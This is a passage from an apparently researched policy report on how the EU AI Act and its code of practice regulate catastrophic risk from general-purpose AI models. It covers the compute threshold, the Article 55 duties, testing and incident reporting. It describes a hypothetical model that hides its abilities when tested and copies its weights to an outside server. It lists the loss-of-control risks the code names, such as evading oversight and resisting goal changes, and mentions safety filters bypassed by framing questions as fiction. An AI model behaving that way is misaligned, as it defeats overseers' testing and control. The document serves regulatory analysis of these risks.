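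The governments' other concern was competition. They wanted European companies to be able to catch up with American ones, and lobbying by the French start-up Mistral AI was one cause of France's position, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted "to play in the top AI league worldwide", as quoted in The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

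The governments opposed two tiers even though a tier for the largest models would have spared most European start-ups. Brussels Signal reported their reasoning that customers might trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the big, mostly American ones. That could happen, but applying the rules to every provider would address the concern just as well as applying them to none.

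Industry groups supported the three governments. Fifteen associations led by CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for rules only on high-risk applications. DigitalEurope (2023), another trade association, warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product into line with the Act. However, this figure was for companies that sell products, the same companies FLI hoped to relieve by moving some of the work to the model's developer.

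### The campaign for binding rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to the joint paper point by point in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). Opponents of binding rules argued that the law regulates no other product at the level of the underlying model. FLI answered that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models and treat them as products, and that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. Some compared a model to a hammer, which its maker cannot stop anyone from misusing. FLI replied that gun-rights advocates make the same argument, and that limits on making and distributing a dangerous technology can reduce harm regardless of who ends up with it.

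FLI's strongest evidence was that the Commission could not stop the social network X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Model cards, which Google researchers had introduced in 2019, would add little because many developers already published them. Developers also write their own, usually without an outside check. FLI exaggerated, though, when it claimed that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", because model cards would have been compulsory and penalties were possible later.

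FLI had tried to answer the competition argument in July. Brakel and Uuk argued that Europe's place in AI depended on investment, talent and computing power, and cited aviation as an industry that strict rules had not held back. The risk of dying on a flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while passenger traffic grew by about 5% a year. The example shows that a regulated industry can grow, but airlines were already well established, so it reveals little about how regulation affects a start-up with a handful of engineers.

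On 26 November, 18 academics and policy specialists, including the Yale philosopher Luciano Floridi and the president of the AI4People Institute, sent the leaders of the three countries the institute's letter *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). They argued that self-regulation rewards companies that neglect safety at the expense of those that invest in it. They also argued that if each company or sector wrote its own rules, the resulting patchwork would be costly for regulators to supervise. The signatories mentioned discrimination, privacy and national security, but not extinction or loss of control.

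ControlAI commissioned YouGov to poll about 1,100 adults in each of France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 21 and 28 November, starting three days after the joint paper circulated. In every country, more than two-thirds thought governments should have the power to disable AI systems that prove dangerous, according to ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development*. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported that over 80% wanted AI developers, rather than the smaller businesses that use their models, to be liable for damage. The results gave the campaign a news story a week before the final negotiations. They are weaker evidence on the dispute itself, since most people had probably never considered how a code of conduct differs from a statutory duty, and few would object to disabling a dangerous system.

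Opposition to the joint paper extended beyond the safety organisations. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that German data protection authorities had called for rules on foundation models. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) argued that failing to regulate them would be a serious mistake, and the campaign network Avaaz organised a joint letter. FLI also cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small businesses and had complained that its members would bear the burden. Small businesses, privacy regulators and people worried about catastrophe could all support binding duties for developers without agreeing on which danger mattered most.

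Much of the disagreement was about whether anyone other than the developer could prevent the harm. A recruitment firm can test its own hiring tool for bias, even if badly. But if a person asks a model directly for help spreading a disease, no company other than the developer may be able to notice. The three governments recognised the danger, since they proposed that codes should protect models "against abuse", but they would have relied on developers to act voluntarily until the EU had agreed on penalties.

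### The two-tier compromise

The Commission drafted a compromise that avoided the term "foundation models" but required the makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Fortune (2023) described this as "weak sauce" compared with what the Parliament wanted. A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The politicians met on 6 December and announced a deal late on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks by the count of Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying.

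The deal created two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. A provider whose model carries "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, run adversarial tests on it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models.

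The three governments failed to prevent either binding duties or tiers, but codes of practice survived in a different role, as a way for providers to show that they are meeting their legal duties. The Parliament got its duties for developers, but gave up the requirement that every provider look for risks to health, safety and democracy. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, describes the result as limited duties for a very few models and self-regulation for the rest. This understates the lower tier, whose documentation duties are law, but it is nearly accurate for catastrophic risk. If a smaller model could help someone create a pathogen, its developer would have no duty under these rules to find out unless the Commission moved the model into the upper tier.

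The details of the deal remained unclear for weeks while officials completed the text. The table compares that text with FLI's demands from July.

| FLI's demand, July 2023 | Compromise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One broad category for all general-purpose AI, however the provider sells it | Covers all general-purpose models, but with different duties in each tier | Partly won |
| Duties in the Act itself | Main duties in the Act; details in a code of practice | Won |
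| No exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses | Duties for models apply whatever uses the provider rules out | Won |
| Outside assessment and a certificate before release | Providers evaluate their own models and need no certificate | Lost |
| "Know your customer" checks | No such duty | Lost |
| Automatic logs and reports of dangerous events | Upper-tier providers record and report serious incidents; no duty to build in logs | Partly won |
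| Harm to "society as a whole" counts when classifying high-risk systems | Counts in the definition of systemic risk, but not in the test for high-risk systems | Partly won |
| Independent AI Office | AI Office inside the Commission | Partly won |
| Information about planned releases | Providers notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold | Partly won |
| Access to models for approved researchers | No such right | Lost |
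| Public review every two years | Public review every four years | Partly won |

FLI's demands about who has duties fared best, and its demands about who checks that those duties are met fared worst. The three demands it clearly lost would each have brought someone other than the provider into closer contact with a model or its users. Without them, regulators depend heavily on what a company reports about its own model, at least until they open an investigation. The certificate was the most serious loss for anyone worried about catastrophe, because it was the only demand that would have let an outsider block a model's release.

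Campaigners judged the outcome very differently. Corporate Europe Observatory considered it a major victory for the big technology companies. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among the organisation's achievements. Much of the difference depends on what the deal is compared with, since it was weaker than the Parliament's June text but much stronger than the three governments' November paper. ControlAI does not show that its campaign changed any negotiator's mind, and the Parliament had its own reasons to resist the exemption because it had voted for binding duties by a large majority.

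France, Germany and Italy eventually accepted the compromise. On 2 February 2024, the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text, according to the law firm Gide (2024).

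## How catastrophic risk was written into law as "systemic risk"

The December 2023 compromise reserved the strictest duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". Neither the Act's definition of that term nor the recital explaining it uses the word "catastrophic" or "existential". Whether the law covers the dangers that safety organisations fear depends on how officials and judges interpret the definition.

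### The definition, clause by clause

Point 65 of the 68 definitions in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines systemic risk. It begins by limiting the term to dangers "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to point 63, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different products. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

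The definition thus compares models with one another and sets no absolute level of danger. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Commission has no fixed level in mind and expects the required level to change as capabilities increase. Suppose a leading model becomes the first that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Two years later, a start-up trains an equally capable model far more cheaply, but by then the leading models are more capable. The virus would be just as deadly, yet the start-up's model might no longer count as one of the most advanced. If the Commission knew about the model, it could still apply the stricter rules because of the model's impact.

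The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. This requirement probably reflects the Act's legal basis, which, as Gstrein and colleagues note, is mainly the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its single market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A pandemic would therefore qualify through its effects on health, while a model that much of European business relied on could qualify through its reach, even before it had harmed anyone.

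The words "reasonably foreseeable" matter for catastrophic risk because they make the definition of systemic risk more open to forecasts than the Commission's 2021 list of high-risk uses. The Commission had limited that list to dangers that had already materialised or probably soon would. Article 3 also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an unlikely disaster can count if it would be severe enough. A provider could still cite the disagreement among experts to argue that loss of control is not reasonably foreseeable.

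Finally, the harm must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the companies and customers between the developer and the final user. This requirement fits FLI's 2022 argument that one flaw in a model reaches every product built on it, but it fits weapons less well. If someone uses a chatbot to make a virus, the virus spreads through the population, not the value chain. A model that copied itself out of its developer's computers would fit worst. Article 3 does not define "value chain", so a narrow reading remains possible, but the Commission does not appear to favour one. Its online explanation of the guidelines includes "risks related to loss of control over the model" (European Commission) among the systemic risks.

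### Weapons, self-replication and control in Recital 110

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts to interpret it, but they impose no duties of their own. Recital 110 opens with familiar public dangers, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes. It then gives a list of concerns that it attributes to "international approaches":

- deliberate misuse, and unplanned "issues of control" connected with alignment
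- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including easier access to weapons
- cyber attack, including the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- a single event that sets off harm across a whole city, community or field of activity

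In August 2021, Clarke and colleagues asked the Commission to mention alignment in the article on robustness. The Act mentions it in a recital instead. The recital's reference to control is also brief, and could mean either a fault that engineers can fix quickly or a permanent loss of human authority. The largest disaster it describes would affect a city, but the recital's examples are explicitly not exhaustive, so a regulator can consider worse ones.

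The recital covers the concerns of both safety and rights organisations without ranking them. This is a problem for a regulator with few staff, because the recital gives no reason to examine a model's knowledge of pathogens before its political bias. The code of practice later singled out four risks for particular attention, including loss of control.

### What the Act borrowed from banking and platform law

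In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one institution will spread through the whole system. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, sound banks also struggled to borrow, because lenders could not tell which bank would fail next. EU law defines the term as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Supervisors identify the most important banks by their size, complexity and links to other institutions, and make them hold extra capital.

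The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, extended the term beyond finance. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks. It lists four groups of harm without giving a general definition: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and harm to health, minors and personal well-being.

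Like banking law, the AI Act imposes extra rules on a few companies because of their importance. Its method is closer to that of the DSA, since each company studies and reduces the risks from its own product under the Commission's supervision. The borrowed term "systemic risk" was useful to people worried about catastrophe because it was already respectable in Brussels, it justified stricter treatment of a few large developers, and legislators could vote for it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

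The term "systemic risk" fits AI catastrophes imperfectly. A bank's failure is systemic because of the bank's connections, whereas a model could help someone make a weapon without any connection to other models. Many AI systems without high-impact capabilities might also cause serious harm by interacting. The Act's definition would be hard to apply to that harm, because the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

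The definition also gives no extra weight to permanent harm. Governments can rescue a bank and a platform can change its recommendations, though often at great expense, but extinction can't be reversed.

The greatest loss was in oversight. Banks need a licence, and supervisors test whether they could survive a crisis. The DSA requires an independent audit at least once a year and gives approved researchers a way to get platform data. The AI Act has no equivalent of any of these for general-purpose models. Two of FLI's unsuccessful demands, outside certification and access for researchers, therefore already had partial precedents in EU law.

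### How a model enters the upper tier

The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as the Commission's examples of playing chess, transcribing speech or predicting the weather, does not qualify however much computing power it used. The same reasoning would probably exclude the drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons, so these rules miss some specialised models with obvious catastrophic uses.

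Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

Annex XIII lists the criteria for such a decision. The Commission must consider the model's size, training data, computing power, test results, autonomy and access to tools. It must also consider the model's reach and its types of input and output, such as biological sequences. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

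Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Recital 112 notes that providers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The guidelines ask them to make an estimate before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore learn of a powerful model well before its release.

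A provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as test results showing that the model is much weaker than the leading ones, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards make a model harmless, because it regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. This is a sound rule for catastrophic risk, since someone who steals or uses the model may be able to remove the safeguards. If the Commission has designated a model by decision, the provider can request a review after six months, but only with new reasons.

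### A worked estimate

For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, which gives the factor of 6.

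| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above the threshold |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Below the threshold |

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and an error of that size would not change either result. The smaller model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

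Companies can also calculate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip that can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach the threshold in about 23 days.

### A rough proxy for danger

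The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. One reason is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model in the table writes a trillion tokens of unpublished training text for the 70-billion-parameter model. The provider of the smaller model must count the operations that produced this text, roughly 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, but not the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> used to train the larger model. The smaller model's total stays below the threshold, even if the model has acquired much of the larger one's ability. The threshold also doesn't count the computing power a model uses when it answers questions, although models can often solve harder problems if they work on them for longer.

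Better training methods cause a similar problem, because they let companies reach the same ability with fewer operations. Under Recital 111, the threshold should change over time to reflect such improvements, and capability tests should supplement it. The Commission can make both changes without a new law. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the AI omnibus amendments, still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing becomes cheaper, and it still misses an unusually efficient developer.

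CFG nevertheless judged the threshold the best method available in 2024, and called it more ambitious than the American one, which was ten times higher. The threshold's main advantage is that a company can count operations before a model exists, whereas it can test for dangerous abilities only afterwards. The threshold also partly avoids the problem Percy Liang raised in 2022, because officials can decide who has duties without evaluating a model.

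The two exceptions are supposed to correct the errors. A provider can contest the classification of a harmless model, and the Commission can designate a dangerous one below the threshold. The second correction is less reliable, because the developer of a small but dangerous model has no duty to announce it, whereas a company that wants to escape the duties will bring its case to the Commission. The Commission has looked into other measures, and its research centre published a study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Reach would help to identify a popular model with a widespread flaw, but it would be a poor guide to the danger of a model with only a few users if one of them used it to build a weapon.

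### The duties in Article 55

Once a model is in the upper tier, Article 55 gives its provider four further duties.

The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Article 55 does not itself require external testers. According to Recital 114, the evaluation should take place in particular before the first release, through internal or independent testing "as appropriate".

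The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. This is the central duty for catastrophic risk, but the article does not specify how much risk is too much. For example, a company that finds its model gives useful advice on nerve agents must reduce the danger, but not to any set level before release.

The third duty is to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss may fall outside this definition. If a model copied itself to an outside server and engineers deleted the copy before it did any damage, the company might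 have nothing to report, even though the event would be among the most important warnings a regulator could receive.

Lastly, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, because someone who steals the model can ignore every other safeguard.

If a provider does not follow the code of practice or a harmonised European standard (once one exists), it must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to meet these duties.

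### Dangers that arise before a sale

The duties begin when a company places a model on the market, as Recital 97 explains. Article 3 defines this as the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. But a model can be dangerous before then. Thieves might steal it, as CFG warned, an employee might misuse it, or it might copy itself or help train a more powerful successor. Recital 110 names the last two dangers, but they could occur without any sale.

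No provider needs a licence to train or release a model either. It notifies the Commission, carries out its own assessment and may then proceed. The AI Office can ultimately have a model withdrawn, but Recital 112 says compliance may be harder to ensure after an open-source release. Open-source models in the upper tier are therefore not exempt from the duties, but anyone who later modifies one may escape them. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model in the table, that would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, far more than someone would normally need to remove its safeguards.

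The Commission addresses the timing problem by interpreting a model's life broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run, and the provider must assess systemic risks continuously from then on. Everything the same company later builds from that run counts as the same model, so if the company sells one version and keeps a more capable one for its own staff, the duties should cover both. This closes part of the gap, but a new training run starts a new model, which the company may use internally for a long time before selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2025, revised May 2026).

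Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly excludes such models from the exemption. The 2025 guidelines also treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the process is essential for serving customers or affects people's rights in the EU.

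Other provisions favour the companies. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo also examines two exemptions in Article 2, one for models that serve only scientific research and development, and one for research, testing and development before release.

A Californian company might train a model and use it only to design the next one. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to a future product. The company could reply that designing a model is research and development in the ordinary sense. Its location might also help, because under Article 3 a company that uses an AI system in-house "puts it into service" only if that use is in the EU, and this company's engineers are in California. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative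 answer.

This is a serious weakness for anyone concerned about loss of control. Pistillo describes the fear that AI systems could take over more and more of the design of their successors, until progress became too fast for people to understand or control the result. That process could be well advanced before the company sold anything.

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), written for the European Policy Centre in Brussels and published in September, criticised the code of practice for lacking measures to reduce the risks of internal and unreleased models. Companies have to give the AI Office a full report only when they release a model, and Torchio and Goodger warned that regulators might therefore discover new dangers too late. They proposed interim reports before release. Safety advocates contributed to this criticism, since the paper thanks experts from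 FLI and Pour Demain, another policy organisation, for their contributions.

Tying the duties to the market lets the EU bind foreign companies that want European customers, wherever they train their models. If the duties depended on where training happened, they would miss most of the leading developers, which are American or Chinese. Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, which is a fair description for models intended for European customers. It is much harder for the EU to reach a model that its developer never intends to sell in Europe. California is better placed to regulate such models because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. Its law SB 53, which Pistillo contrasts with the AI Act, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk" from the internal use of their models.

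## The code of practice and its enforcement

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is too much. The legislators left these details to a voluntary code of practice because testing methods were still immature and experts can revise a code much faster than the Parliament and the Council can amend a law.

Safety organisations thus had a second chance to win versions of the three demands that FLI had clearly lost in 2023: outside assessment before release, "know your customer" checks and researchers' access to models.

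### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Commission gave the drafting to 13 independent experts. More than 1,000 participants contributed, including model developers, small companies, academics, rightsholders, AI safety experts and civil society groups, according to the IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and one each on assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it within companies.

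Those last three groups produced the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists their chairs as Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Bengio, a computer scientist, had signed FLI's pause letter in 2023 and led the *International AI Safety Report*, so at least one chair already took loss of control seriously. But the Commission chose him, and his appointment does not show that any organisation lobbied successfully.

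The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). They had planned to finish in May 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but the final text appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. Participants and observers could comment on the March draft until the end of that month, through a survey mentioned in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That draft moved discrimination from the risks every provider must assess to a list of optional ones, which angered rights organisations.

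It is much harder to establish who obtained which change. In their statement on the final text, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs credit feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts" but do not link any clause to a particular group. Companies had their own channels to the drafters, which themselves became controversial. The final text can still be compared with the demands that safety organisations had already made in public, to see how far it meets them.

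### The four specified risks

Companies that sign the chapter must look for systemic risks in two ways. They compile their own list, drawing on risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also examine four specified risks, whatever their own search turns up:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it significantly easier to obtain or use such weapons, or significantly increases the damage they could do.
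- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically or letting attackers hit many targets at once.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

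For each specified risk, the company must define measurable levels of danger, called tiers. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Recital 110 of the Act mentions "issues of control" only briefly, while the chapter lists specific possible sources of systemic risk. They include a model's ability to evade oversight, copy itself or automate AI research, and its tendency to resist changes to its goals, seek power or collude with other AI systems. The chapter defines deception to include a model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. It also lists irreversibility as a feature that contributes to systemic risk, which the Act's definition does not.

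These provisions specify what a company should look for, but not how to find it. The October 2026 review of the evidence found that tests for loss of control are still immature, so a company could run the best ones available and learn little. The chapter's precautionary principle partly addresses this. Signatories recognise that the principle matters most for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data, and that they should take current trends in AI research into account.

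### One model from training to release

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, drew mainly on the chapter when it wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample safety policy for a fictional developer. METR presents the policy as a way to address "potential catastrophic risks". The example below also uses a fictional developer to illustrate the procedure, with invented test results and tiers.

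For example, a company that has signed the code might train a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, five times the threshold. After notifying the Commission, it has four weeks to approve a safety framework describing how it will manage systemic risks. It must also approve the framework at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five working days.

The company sets the tiers in its framework. For biological weapons, it chooses three. A tier 1 model repeats what textbooks contain, a tier 2 model helps someone with basic laboratory training past steps that usually defeat beginners, and a tier 3 model helps an expert design a more dangerous virus. The code does not supply these tiers, but it requires a company's tiers to be measurable, to be based on capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also estimate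 when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its existing models have reached.

**Identifying the risks.** During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen, such as each doubling of computing power. Before release, it must do a full assessment, which begins with risk scenarios. In one, a biology student asks the model how to grow a virus. In another, the model detects that engineers are testing it, hides some of its abilities and later copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server.

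To analyse these risks, the company gathers existing research and incident records, then tests the model. For the virus scenario, it asks one group of volunteers to plan laboratory work with the model's help and another with only a search engine. The first group gets twice as many steps right. For the copying scenario, engineers place the model in a simulated company network and watch whether it tries to copy itself out. The chapter also requires open-ended testing to catch unexpected behaviour. The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely and severe each harm would be, in figures or in words such as "moderate".

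Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The company does not need them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. It must justify either exception to the AI Office.

The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable. The volunteers' results put the model in tier 2. Under the company's framework, a tier 2 model needs filters on its answers, training to refuse dangerous requests and strong protection against theft. Without these safeguards the risk is unacceptable, and the company may not develop the model further, use it or sell it. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and users may find ways round the safeguards.

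To reduce the risks, the company adds the filters, retrains the model and plans to open it to vetted customers first. Then it repeats the assessment. The outside evaluators get past the filters within an afternoon by presenting their questions as scenes from a novel, so the engineers have to improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment again.

The company must also improve its security, planning for attackers comparable to ten professional hackers with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing tools for major attacks. It must plan for insider threats too, which the chapter defines to include AI models themselves. A company need not take these precautions for a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

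By the day of release, the company gives the AI Office a model report. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It includes the test results, at least five random examples of the model's responses from each relevant test, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

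The company does not need the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report as late as 15 working days after release, and a shorter version in the meantime. Officials might therefore learn the details of the virus tests three weeks after customers start using the model.

After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which run from when it learns that the model was involved.

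| Consequence of the model's involvement | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

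### What the code recovered from the 2023 defeats

Safety organisations made their clearest gain on outside evaluation. Recital 114 of the Act lets providers choose between internal and independent testing, whereas the chapter makes independent testing the normal practice. This still falls well short of the certificate FLI had wanted, because the company selects its own evaluators, who can't block a release however bad their findings.

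The code also gives researchers some of the access that the Act denied them. After release, a company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier one. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is especially useful because it lets evaluators see what a thief could do with the model. The company still writes the criteria for selecting evaluators, but it may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 working days.

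"Know your customer" checks are the measure least reflected in the chapter. The nearest equivalent is limiting access to vetted users, which it gives only as an example of a possible safeguard.

The drafters left the main decision on risk thresholds to the companies. Each company defines its own tiers, tests its own model and decides whether the result is acceptable. Two companies could set different limits for the same danger, and the more cautious one might lose customers. FLI had not proposed a limit of its own in 2023 either. Requiring companies to write down their limits in advance still has some value, because a company that changes a tier after a disappointing test must record the change and explain it to the AI Office.

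The incident rules partly close the gap that Article 55 left for escapes that do no damage. The code lists self-copying among the breaches that companies must report within five days. However, its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, so a company could argue that an escape without harm is not a "serious incident". The code calls such an event a "near miss", which can oblige the company to reassess its framework and update its model report but has no short deadline of its own.

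The chairs considered the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" but thought the Commission had much left to do. They wanted it to review the chapter about every two years, open a channel for whistleblowers and create a unit to track frontier AI developments. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with better pay and faster hiring, on the model of the UK's AI Security Institute.

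They also worried about the computing threshold. They had written the chapter for the 5 to 15 companies they expected it to cover, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. A regulator that has to read hundreds of reports will have less time for the few models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, while an earlier version listed 28. Most of the organisations no longer listed are little known, so the change matters little for catastrophic risk. The list includes no major Chinese developer.

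Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code does go beyond the Act in at least one respect, because it expects outside testing where the Act would allow a company to test its model alone.

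Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the code's rules on catastrophic risk. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright rules an overreach (The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)).

Meta must still show in some other way that it meets all its duties, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not immunity, since under the chapter following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

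### The powers that began in August 2026

For the first year after the duties began to apply, the Commission had no power to enforce them. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four main powers, which Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out by article:

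- **Article 91:** demand documents and information
- **Article 92:** evaluate a model and require the provider to give access to it
- **Article 93:** order a provider to take corrective measures
- **Article 101:** impose fines

A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, but normally only after its release.

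A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the technical means of access to a model, the selection of independent experts, and a company's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the institute had welcomed the "much-needed legal certainty" and several provisions it thought would help the EU scrutinise models.

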